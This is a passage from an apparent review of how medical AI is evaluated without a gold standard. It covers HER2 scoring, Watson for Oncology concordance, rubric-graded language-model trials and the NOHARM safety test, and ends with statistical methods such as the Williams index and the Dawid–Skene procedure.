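The choice of panel matters more for HER2, a protein that some breast cancers make in large amounts. Pathologists stain a tissue sample and score it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, and the score helps doctors choose drugs. Newer drugs also work in some cancers with low levels of the protein, so the faint difference between 0 and 1+ can now affect treatment. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* (2025) cites studies in which agreement between pathologists ranged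 from 29% to 94%. According to *HER2 scoring interpretation concordance across computational pathology models* (ASCO AI in Oncology), a working group that compared AI tools for HER2 found "no universally accepted reference standard" for the lowest levels.

Shamshoian and colleagues (2026), in *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, asked 20 pathologists to score 200 breast cancers with and without an AI tool from PathAI. Five other experts supplied the reference scores. The pathologists agreed with one another more when they used the tool, and at the lower cut-offs they also matched more of the panel's positive scores. But the tool's own accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". This would be expected if some experts call faint staining 0 and others call it 1+, since a program with a fixed threshold would agree with one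 group more than the other.

The same problem makes it harder to decide whether doctors should be allowed to overrule AI. Some of the 20 pathologists overrode the tool far more often than others, and those who were more accurate without it also made better overrides. An override counted as better if it was closer to the five experts' judgment, so a different five might have approved of different overrides.

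Readers' overall agreement with an AI can stay the same even when their individual judgments change. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, October 2026) compared one AI's decisions with those of five readers who were marking cell nuclei on slides from five patients. The readers went over 1,144 spots, first without help and later with suggestions from a different algorithm. In each round, they agreed with the AI on 54.7% of spots. Yet in 19.6% of the cases where a reader judged the same spot twice, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI, and the switches in each direction almost exactly cancelled out.

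The 54.7% agreement is only slightly above chance. The readers marked a nucleus at more than 80% of the spots and the AI at 52%, so chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, which makes kappa only 0.07. Olayinka also estimated how often the AI would agree with a new reader of similar skill, and got 53% or 58% depending on whether the model included a tendency for people and the AI to find the same nuclei easy to see. Varying the assumptions more widely and leaving out one patient's slide at a time gave estimates from about 41% to 65%. Five readers and five patients are too few to show which assumptions are right. Olayinka warns against reading any of these figures as accuracy.

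### A benefit that depended on doubtful knees

The reference standard can also change how much AI help appears to benefit people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély tested this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, a November 2026 study of 51 Hungarian high-school students aged 15 to 18 with no medical training. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about clinicians, but it shows clearly how the scoring works.

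The students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI system and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI matched the original labels from a public research collection on only 70% of them. AI help raised the students' accuracy, measured against those labels, from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002).

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing the original labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as "doubtful", between healthy and arthritic. On the remaining 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.18).

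Most of the drop in benefit came from excluding the 23 doubtful knees, where AI help had raised the score by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the others. On the remaining 27 images, the benefit was small and non-significant even with the original labels. The data therefore don't quite support the conclusion that the original labels were wrong and that better ones exposed a false benefit. A fairer test keeps all 50 images and changes only the labels. When Baltay and colleagues counted the doubtful knees as healthy, the benefit vanished, and when they counted them as arthritic, it was about half the original size and not significant.

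On the doubtful knees, then, the AI had mostly taught the students to give the research collection's labels, which had also been used to train it. Whether that made them more accurate depends on whether those labels are right, and the new panel's labels are not obviously better. Its members agreed at a kappa of only 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. There may also have been a small real benefit, since two secondary analyses of the 27 clearer images reached significance. But those images were a poor test of skill because the panel called 21 of them arthritic. A student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, the same as the AI.

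### When the AI votes on the answer

Unlike all these studies, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) used the AI's own readings directly in setting the reference labels. It tested SignalRAY, a commercial program that more than 2,300 veterinary clinics use, on 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats. Eleven veterinary radiologists each reported on about half the sets. The researchers labelled a finding abnormal if at least half the observers, including SignalRAY, called it abnormal.

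Each set of X-rays had, on average, between five and six radiologists' reports, so the program's vote could decide the answer it was marked against. It did so if six radiologists split evenly. If five split three to two in favour of "normal" and the program's vote was "abnormal", the tie counted as abnormal and the program was marked correct.

The program scored 90.2%, behind only one of the 11 radiologists, and the study concluded that it performed almost as well as the best of them. In a commentary on the study, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called this circular logic, since the program's own answers helped determine which answers counted as correct. They are right that the score is not an independent measure of accuracy. But the radiologists also voted on the findings used to score them, so the method inflated their scores too, and it isn't clear that the program gained more than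 they did. Scoring each observer against the votes of the others would have avoided this problem.

Joslyn and colleagues are just as worried about other features of the study, some of which probably matter more. The consensus was "normal" for 84% of findings, so a program that called everything normal would have scored 84%. SignalRAY detected only 69% of abnormalities, and ten of the 11 radiologists detected more. The researchers also counted trivial abnormalities as abnormal and treated anything a radiologist left out of a report as "normal". A radiologist who saw a trivial abnormality but didn't mention it was therefore marked as having missed it.

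Studies of human patients can be circular in a less obvious way. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested software for detecting blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The researchers assumed that the software and the radiologist's report were correct whenever they agreed, and experts reviewed only the disagreements. Any clot that both missed therefore went undetected, which made both look more accurate than they were.

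Mistakes shared by the software and the radiologists don't change the gap between their accuracies, because the method counts a scan as correctly read whenever the two agree. If both made the same mistake on 20 scans out of 1,000, each accuracy would rise by two percentage points. The gap depends entirely on the scans where they disagreed, so a fair comparison requires the reviewers to have settled those fairly. In this study the reviewers could see both the radiologists' report and the software's output, and a reviewer who trusted one more than the other could have biased the result.

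### Agreement or accuracy

Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) argue in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that a study should report "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity" only if its reference standard is a widely agreed gold standard or, where there is none, a substitute closely tied to patient outcomes. They say studies with a weaker standard should instead report agreement with a comparison method.

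An algorithm's agreement with a panel is also hard to interpret without knowing how well human experts agree with the same panel. The MYCIN team could not interpret its 75% approval rate for the same reason. In the retina study, the algorithm agreed with the specialists' consensus at a weighted kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the three ophthalmologists. This supports the claim that the algorithm agrees with a panel of specialists about as well as an ophthalmologist does.

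Changing the wording would make it clear that a claim to outperform the panel needs evidence from another source, though it would not make the studies more informative.

### What biopsies, scans and follow-up leave open

Such evidence exists for many imaging tasks, which is their main advantage over treatment decisions. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (2026), three radiologists and two surgeons settled each diagnosis from hospital records and any later X-rays, CT or MRI scans, without seeing the AI's answers. This standard can show that every doctor was wrong, as the operations could in the Leeds study of abdominal pain.

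It can do so only for patients who have further tests or come back, so a fracture that heals without anyone suspecting it is recorded as no fracture. A mild case of appendicitis could have been misrecorded in the same way in Leeds. Cancer screening also has this weakness. If an AI flags a mammogram that two radiologists have passed, and nobody recalls the woman for a biopsy, nobody will know whether the AI was right until a tumour appears, perhaps years later. By then it may be unclear whether the tumour was there when the mammogram was taken.

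Scoring rules can also reintroduce expert opinion. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used CT scans to establish whether patients had any of seven abnormalities, such as a collapsed lung. Since a chest X-ray can't show everything a CT scan does, radiologists then judged whether each abnormality was visible on the X-ray. This sensibly avoids penalizing the software for missing what nobody could see. But if an AI can detect traces that radiologists can't, it would outperform them in those cases, and this rule relies on radiologists to decide which abnormalities are visible.

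Biopsies have limits too, as the disagreement over atypia showed. Even when a biopsy correctly identifies cancer, the value of finding it can be uncertain, because some small cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. Similarly, a scan can establish that a frail 90-year-old has a broken hip, but not whether she should have an operation.

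## AI treatment advice judged by physicians

In the 2010s, hospitals in several countries tried out Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Staff entered the patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It drew on American guidelines, published research and the experience of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Researchers usually judged the program by its concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched the clinicians'.

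### Concordance with tumour boards

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of a tumour board in Bengaluru, India, for 638 breast cancers. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, whereas Watson's advice for all the cases dated from 2016. Because drugs and guidelines had changed in the meantime, the researchers asked the board to review every case in which its decision differed from Watson's advice. After this review, concordance was 93%.

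Concordance was 73% before the review, according to *Journal Review*, a critique of the study (Coiera, 2018). It was reasonable for the board to review its decisions, but it reviewed only those that disagreed with Watson, so concordance could rise but not fall. The board and Watson had agreed on about 466 cases and disagreed on 172. To reach 93%, the board must have switched to one of Watson's options in about 127 of those 172. If it changed its mind that often, it would probably have changed some of its other 466 decisions too. If it had moved away from Watson's options in one in ten of those, concordance would have been 86%.

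The 93% also counts any treatment that Watson listed as "for consideration". Coiera notes that the paper did not say how long these lists were, and a list of ten treatments will often include the board's choice. In the first comparison, Watson recommended the board's choice outright in only 46% of cases. Watson also relied on two oncology fellows to read the charts and decide what to enter, and nobody checked whether the two would have entered the same things.

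*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found less agreement among 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at a Korean hospital. The hospital's team chose a treatment that Watson recommended in 41.5% of cases, and one that Watson either recommended or listed "for consideration" in 87.7%. Most of the 38 cases without a recommended treatment came from differences between Korean and American practice. For 19 patients who had had surgery, the team chose S-1, a drug that Korean doctors use routinely and American doctors do not. In another 11 cases, the team avoided drug combinations that Korean health insurance did not cover. Only two mismatches arose because Watson did not account for a complicated medical history.

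Watson's concordance with clinicians depends heavily on where they work. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies of Watson, with concordance rates from 23% to 96%. Where the clinicians trained may matter too. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer specialists chose treatments for the same set of patients. The one who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering picked Watson's recommended option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

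### Why concordance cannot show superiority

A program can do better than a tumour board only if it recommends a different treatment in some cases, and each of these differences lowers its concordance with the board.

Suppose that each case has a right answer, and that the program and the board each name one treatment. As with the software for finding blood clots, only the disagreements can separate them:

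program's accuracy − board's accuracy = (share of cases where only the program is right) − (share where only the board is right)

If concordance is *c*, neither share on the right can be larger than 1 − *c*. With 93% concordance, the program could be up to 7 percentage points better or worse than the board. With 41.5%, it could be up to 58.5 points better or worse. High concordance can therefore support the claim that a program is about as good as a board, which would matter to a hospital without cancer specialists, but no level of concordance can show that the program is better. Watson's figures are weaker evidence that it is about as good as a board than they appear, because a match with one of several listed options does not mean that Watson would have chosen that option.

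Concordance is even harder to interpret if the clinicians have seen the AI's advice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which the clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list 84% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so some of that agreement may reflect the AI's influence on them.

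### Blinded ratings of treatment plans

When a program and clinicians disagree, researchers can ask other physicians to judge both treatments to find out who was right. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by IBM, paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that patients at a Bangkok hospital had received for breast, colon, rectal or lung cancer. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged every pair in which the two treatments differed, without being told the source of either one. MYCIN's last evaluation had also hidden the source of each treatment from its judges, and Edward Shortliffe, who had helped to build MYCIN, was a co-author of the Bangkok study.

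| Panel's verdict | Pairs (of 313) |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, so no review | 166 |
| Both acceptable, neither preferred | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, clinicians' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the clinicians' acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The abstract reports that 70% of Watson's options were acceptable, but that figure excludes the 19 pairs in which the panel accepted only Watson's option. With those included, and identical treatments counted as acceptable, the share is 76% for Watson and 85% for the clinicians. The panel accepted only the clinicians' treatment in 47 pairs, and the difference between 47 and 19 is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001 on a rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent). Most of the gap comes from lung cancer, where the panel accepted only the clinicians' treatment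 in 19 pairs and only Watson's in four. For breast cancer, the figures were 18 and 15.

Unlike a concordance study, this design could have shown that Watson was better. But the standard favoured the clinicians, because the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices. The panel also considered cost, and in one lung cancer case it preferred Watson's drug because it was more affordable. The review took place in 2019, so some of the treatments the panel rejected had probably been normal when the patients received them in 2017 and 2018. The panel resolved disagreements by consensus, and the paper does not report how often they occurred.

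Raters are easier to blind when they compare two drug names than when they judge the long plans that language models write. They may recognise a model's unlabelled plan from its length, headings or tone. These clues are hard to remove, because shortening a plan can also cut parts of the treatment.

Google's researchers compared full management plans from an AI system and from physicians in a randomised study with patient actors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine* that tabulates such studies, reports that 21 primary care physicians and a system based on Gemini 1.5 Flash each managed patients through 100 scenarios with several visits. Raters judged the first-visit plans appropriate in 95% of cases for the AI and 72% for the physicians. The physicians had to consult by text chat, which they were not used to, and neither side had the patient charts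 that doctors usually review. The study's report, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, notes that there is much less research on how to evaluate management decisions than on how to evaluate diagnosis.

### Ratings of real urgent care visits

Zeltzer and colleagues (2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine*) studied real patients and physicians doing their normal work. HealthDay reports that the study covered 461 visits by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The visits took place at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic in Los Angeles. Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* explains that an AI system interviewed each patient by chat and consulted the medical record before suggesting diagnoses and treatments to the physician. K Health, which runs the clinic with Cedars-Sinai, funded the study.

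Other physicians then rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' as optimal in 67%. They thought the AI's advice was better in 21% of visits and the treating physician's was better in 11%. In the rest, they thought the two were equally good.

The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, so their attitude to AI could have affected the scores in either direction. MYCIN's first evaluators seemed stricter with a computer, while a rater in 2024 might expect a computer to know the guidelines. The raters also often disagreed and needed a third physician to decide. The size of the AI's two-to-one lead could therefore depend on who rated the visits, although this doesn't mean the lead arose by chance.

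The study compared the AI's initial recommendations with the final decisions of physicians who had access to them, not with those of physicians working alone, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). Nobody knows how many physicians looked at the recommendations, but any who did could have adopted good ones, which would have narrowed the gap. The physicians had also spoken to the patients, and the researchers found that physicians were better at adapting to what they learned during the visit, while the AI was better at noticing warning signs and following guidelines. A rater can check for missed warning signs and departures from guidelines in the written record, but the record may not show everything that led a physician to choose a different treatment.

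### Scoring answers against a rubric

Researchers can have experts write a rubric in advance instead of asking for an overall verdict. The rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns. It makes grading more consistent and prevents the experts from changing their standard after they see an answer. Graders can still disagree about whether an answer earns a point, as HealthBench's physicians did.

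Goh and colleagues used this method in a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. Its preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes the task as one "with no clear right answers". The researchers gave 92 physicians five written cases, with open-ended questions about what to do next. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half had only the usual resources. Experts had written the rubrics through a Delphi process, in which members of a group rate proposals, see how the others voted, and revise their ratings over several rounds.

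The physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that covers the trial, reports that GPT-4 improved scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and that physicians who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may explain some of the benefit.

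A score of 36% means that the physicians wrote down about a third of what earned points on the rubric, not that they would have treated 64% of patients wrongly. Some of what they left out may have been important. Other items may have been things they would do without mentioning, or would leave for a later visit.

### The 89% and the 34%

The same five cases produced one of the largest published gaps between AI and physicians. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and compared its scores with those from the earlier trial.

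| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 34% |

After adjusting for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview scored 48 points higher than physicians using their usual resources (95% confidence interval 38 to 59). Two physicians graded the model's answers, with a kappa of 0.71, and a third settled their disagreements. The two graders agreed much more than MYCIN's evaluators did, but their agreement shows only that they applied the rubric in much the same way.

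The new graders scored only o1-preview's answers to these cases, so they knew they were grading a machine. The physicians' scores came from the earlier trial, whose graders may have been stricter. Mixing in some of the physicians' old answers, with the source hidden, would have tested for both problems with little extra work.

The test also used only five cases. In the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the model answered each case once, and the confidence interval ran from 32 to 66 points. In the published version, it answered each case three times, and the interval was much narrower. But repeating the same five cases gives little evidence of how the model would do on others.

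The rubric may also have favoured long answers. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician writing as allenlimd points out that most items add points and none subtract them. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items, with no penalty for unnecessary tests. An abdominal CT scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food.

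An invented rubric shows how much this can matter. Suppose it has 20 items worth one point each:

- A doctor who names eight of them and nothing else scores 40%.
- A model that names 18 of them, along with 15 useless tests, scores 90%.
- If each useless test cost half a point, the model would score 52.5%.

The doctor might well start with the eight most useful steps and decide on the rest after seeing the results. A single written answer cannot show whether that plan is better than ordering everything at once.

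Length probably does not explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, and it scored only 42% on the same cases. The additive rubric applied to the physicians too, and some of what they omitted must have been worth including, since experts had agreed on it. The antibiotics question gave no points for clearly wrong options. Most likely, o1-preview produced a much more complete list of reasonable steps than the physicians wrote down. The scores of 89% and 34% do not measure whether a patient would have been better off with its plan.

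### The same study's emergency room experiment

Other parts of the *Science* study tested diagnosis, and the best-designed of them used 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what was in the record at that point. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

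| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The researchers blinded the graders effectively by cutting every list to at most five diagnoses, spelling out abbreviations and formatting the lists identically. When asked whether each list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The standard was also stronger than a rubric, because two physicians had established each patient's diagnosis from the entire record, including later visits. Even so, the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time (kappa 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion.

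This is good evidence that o1 could name likely diseases from a written record at least as well as these two physicians, but it does not show that o1 would have treated the patients better. The computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objecting to a press release that said the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency department decisions are often about how urgently to see a patient, whether to admit them and what to do immediately. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the result does not mean simply deploying the model would improve care.

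### Rating every possible action

In a third approach, experts rate how appropriate each action in a plan is. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method uses a scale from 1 to 9, on which 7 or more means that the expected benefit clearly outweighs the harm, 3 or less means the reverse, and 4 to 6 means that the balance is uncertain. Raters can judge an action appropriate even if they would have chosen a different one, so two different antibiotics can both score 9.

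In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used this scale to build a test of whether AI advice could harm patients. They drew 100 test cases in ten specialties from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings.

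Leaving out an appropriate action is an error of omission, which is mild if the action was rated 7, moderate if 8 and severe if 9. Recommending an inappropriate action is an error of commission, which is mild if the action was rated 3, moderate if 2 and severe if 1. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe. The main score is a version of F1, the measure that Elangovan and colleagues used for chest X-rays, that gives more weight to serious errors.

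An answer loses points both for inappropriate actions it recommends and for appropriate ones it leaves out. Listing every possible test can therefore lower the score, unlike on the rubric used to grade o1-preview. But the raters considered only medical harm, not cost, so many tests that were merely wasteful ended up in the uncertain category.

These experts rated the list of actions rather than anyone's answer, so the style of an answer could not sway them. A language model then checked which actions each answer contained, and its agreement with physicians (kappa 0.80) was about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). These kappas measure agreement on what an answer said, not on what is good for the patient.

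### Why the experts agreed so often

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on the appropriateness of the actions themselves. Ratings counted as concordant if all three fell within a three-point range, such as 7 to 9, which would happen 19% of the time if three people chose numbers at random. The 95.5% concordance is much higher than the agreement between the sarcoma boards.

This is partly because the question is easier. Specialists who would choose different treatments can still agree that a patient with a simple bladder infection does not need opioids. The 95.5% also covers only actions that the panel classed as appropriate or inappropriate. An action that three raters scored 2, 5 and 8 would probably be classed as uncertain and left out of the calculation. In addition, the test included only cases where every reviewing specialist approved both the case and its recommendations, which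 would tend to exclude patients whom specialists would treat differently.

These choices are sensible for a safety test, because an error is most worrying when every expert agrees that it is one. But they limit what the test can show about superiority, because it provides little evidence about decisions on which specialists disagree. The test also gave no credit for good recommendations, from doctors or AI, that were not on its list of 4,249 actions. This may have affected doctors more often than models, because language models proposed the list, although physicians reviewed every item.

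### What NOHARM found

Twenty recent language models and four AI tools that search the medical literature for clinicians made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

Wu and colleagues then tested 101 primary care and other generalist physicians in a randomised study with GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. Each physician wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher when they could use AI. The difference was larger among those who used it, but this comparison is weaker because the physicians chose whether to use it.

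Many AI systems working alone still outscored physicians who had AI help. The reason may be that physicians exchanged fewer than two messages with the model on average, according to the chat transcripts, and often left out appropriate suggestions it had made. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, so the physicians were contributing something the model had missed. This complicates the argument in the August *JAMA* article that a doctor who supervises a better AI will tend to make its results worse.

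The physicians' low scores may partly reflect how doctors write. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the grading model often marked an action as missing if an answer implied it without stating it. Although the instructions asked both physicians and models for complete plans, a busy doctor who writes "start nitrofurantoin" may assume the patient will be told when to come back, whereas a language model writes it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that generalists may not see all of these items as part of their job.

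The physicians were also generalists, answering questions that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist. Specialists wrote the standard, but none of them answered the cases under the same conditions as the generalists. When Letsinger scored MYCIN's evaluators by one another's judgements, half of them scored higher than the program. Scoring specialists in a similar way here would show whether the models outperform them or only generalists.

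### A recorded diagnosis but no recorded best test

Studies of diagnosis can often avoid these problems when judging the final answer, but not when judging the steps that lead to it. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for a system that works through a case step by step, using AI to simulate a panel of doctors. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. An earlier version of the work, released in 2025, used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as the tests of INTERNIST-1 had, so each case had a recorded diagnosis.

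Nothing comparable exists for the choice of tests. The published case records which tests the hospital ordered, but a different sequence might have led to the diagnosis sooner or with less risk to the patient. The case also contains no results for tests that nobody ordered, so in the 2025 version a language model invented plausible ones when participants asked for them. The researchers could add up what each participant's tests would have cost, but a low total doesn't prove good judgement, since skipping a scan can be reckless even if the patient turns out not to need it.

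The *Science* study had this problem when it used o1-preview to suggest which tests to order next in 136 cases from the same journal. Two physicians compared its suggestions with what the hospital had done, and rated 87.5% of them correct. They gave the same rating 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 because nearly every rating was favourable. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. As allenlimd points out, the graders still called this plan "helpful", because their scale measured whether the useful tests were on the list but not the harm of the others.

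*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, another 2026 study, by Ferber and colleagues in *Nature*, compared AI agents with ten physicians on 311 emergency cases from hospital records and reported diagnoses and requests for procedures separately. The AI reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%. The AI also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. The records can establish the diagnosis, but someone has to judge which procedures were relevant. A physician who reached the right diagnosis without one of them may have had good reason to skip it.

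## Statistical methods for comparing without a gold standard

Doctors had to assess tests without a gold standard long before they assessed AI, and statisticians developed methods for doing so. These methods use only the answers that several raters, human or machine, gave to the same cases. In place of known correct answers, each method relies on an assumption, usually about how the raters' errors are related.

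### Agreement ratios

The Williams index, from 1976, compares a machine's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another:

Williams index = (average agreement between the machine and each expert) / (average agreement between pairs of experts)

An index of 1 means the machine agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other. In the earlier example, three experts are each right 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of questions, and a flawless machine agrees with each of them on 80%, so its index is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18.

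Now suppose the experts always agree, and in 10% of cases they all make the same mistake. The flawless machine agrees with them in the other 90%, so its index is 0.90 / 1.00 = 0.90. A machine that makes the same mistakes as the experts, and no others, has a higher index of 1.

Values above 1 are also ambiguous. In the first example, a machine that copies the majority label agrees with each expert on 84% of questions. Its index is 1.24, higher than the flawless machine's, although it is wrong on about one question in ten. So a high index may reflect greater accuracy or just a stronger tendency to give the majority's answer.

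Vanbelle and Albert, in *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters*, add that the index does not correct for chance. A machine can therefore score well by making the same decision for every patient. In the earlier example, two doctors each treat 90% of patients and agree in 85% of cases. A machine that treats everybody agrees with each doctor in 90% of cases, so its index is 1.06.

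Vanbelle and Albert propose a coefficient that works like kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (*p*ₘ − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the machine's average agreement with the experts, *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and *p*ₘ is the highest average agreement anyone could reach given how the experts split. The machine that treats everybody now scores 0. But even after correcting for chance, a machine can still score higher by copying the majority than by being right. In the three-expert example, if half the right answers are "yes", the flawless machine scores (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.84 − 0.50) = 0.88 and the machine that copies the majority label scores 1.

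The data Williams used contain a real case of this ambiguity. In 1974 a laboratory and three reference laboratories tested the same 28 specimens for syphilis. The laboratory's results matched the reference laboratories' about 65% of the time, and in every mismatch it reported the stronger reaction. The agreement figures fit two explanations, since the laboratory may have been raising false alarms or detecting weak reactions that the others missed.

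### Discrepancy ratios and interchangeability

*Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that uses disagreement instead of agreement. In its simplest form, the discrepancy ratio is the machine's average disagreement with the experts divided by the experts' disagreement with one another, so lower is better. The flawless machine in the first example would get 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.63. For yes-or-no questions, the ratio needs only summary statistics of the labels, which helps when a hospital can't release individual labels.

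Daks and colleagues applied the ratio to two medical imaging tasks and concluded that their models exceeded even the best human experts in the datasets. The ratio can show that a model's answers were closer to the experts' answers than the experts' were to one another's. As with a high Williams index, the model may have been more accurate or only more conventional.

An interchangeability test checks whether replacing one of the experts with the machine would make a noticeable difference. It takes the machine's agreement with the experts and subtracts the experts' agreement with one another. The machine passes if the result is no further below zero than a margin set beforehand. For the flawless machine, the result is +12 percentage points in the first example and −10 in the second. Passing supports the useful but limited claim that the machine behaves like one more member of the panel.

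Researchers can compare each expert with the remaining experts, and the AI with those same remaining experts, so that no expert's own vote counts toward their score. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this leave-one-out design with three dermatologists. All three had judged the photographs good enough to grade in 318 cases, but only 78 of these were usable because of how the public dataset stores the diagnoses. The dermatologists gave more diagnoses per case and were less confident in those 78 cases than in the 240 left out, so the usable cases are probably harder than average.

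### The Dawid–Skene procedure

One can try to estimate how often each rater is wrong instead of comparing agreement rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that every case has one true answer and that each rater has fixed error rates. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely.

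The procedure goes as follows:

1. Guess the truth in each case, for example from the majority label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how common each answer is and how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer in each case. A reliable rater's vote now counts for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

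For a yes-or-no question, step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule:

probability of disease = *D* / (*D* + *H*)

*D* is the prevalence multiplied by each rater's probability of answering as they did if the patient had the disease. *H* is one minus the prevalence, multiplied by each rater's probability of answering as they did if the patient were healthy.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted such a model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had each recorded whether the lining of the lungs was thickened. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening, and gave these error rates:

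| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among healthy men | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases among affected men | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

Suppose that only radiologist 1 reports thickening. Then

*D* = 0.054 × 0.765 × 0.356 × 0.251 = 0.0037

*H* = 0.946 × 0.011 × 0.965 × 0.990 = 0.0099

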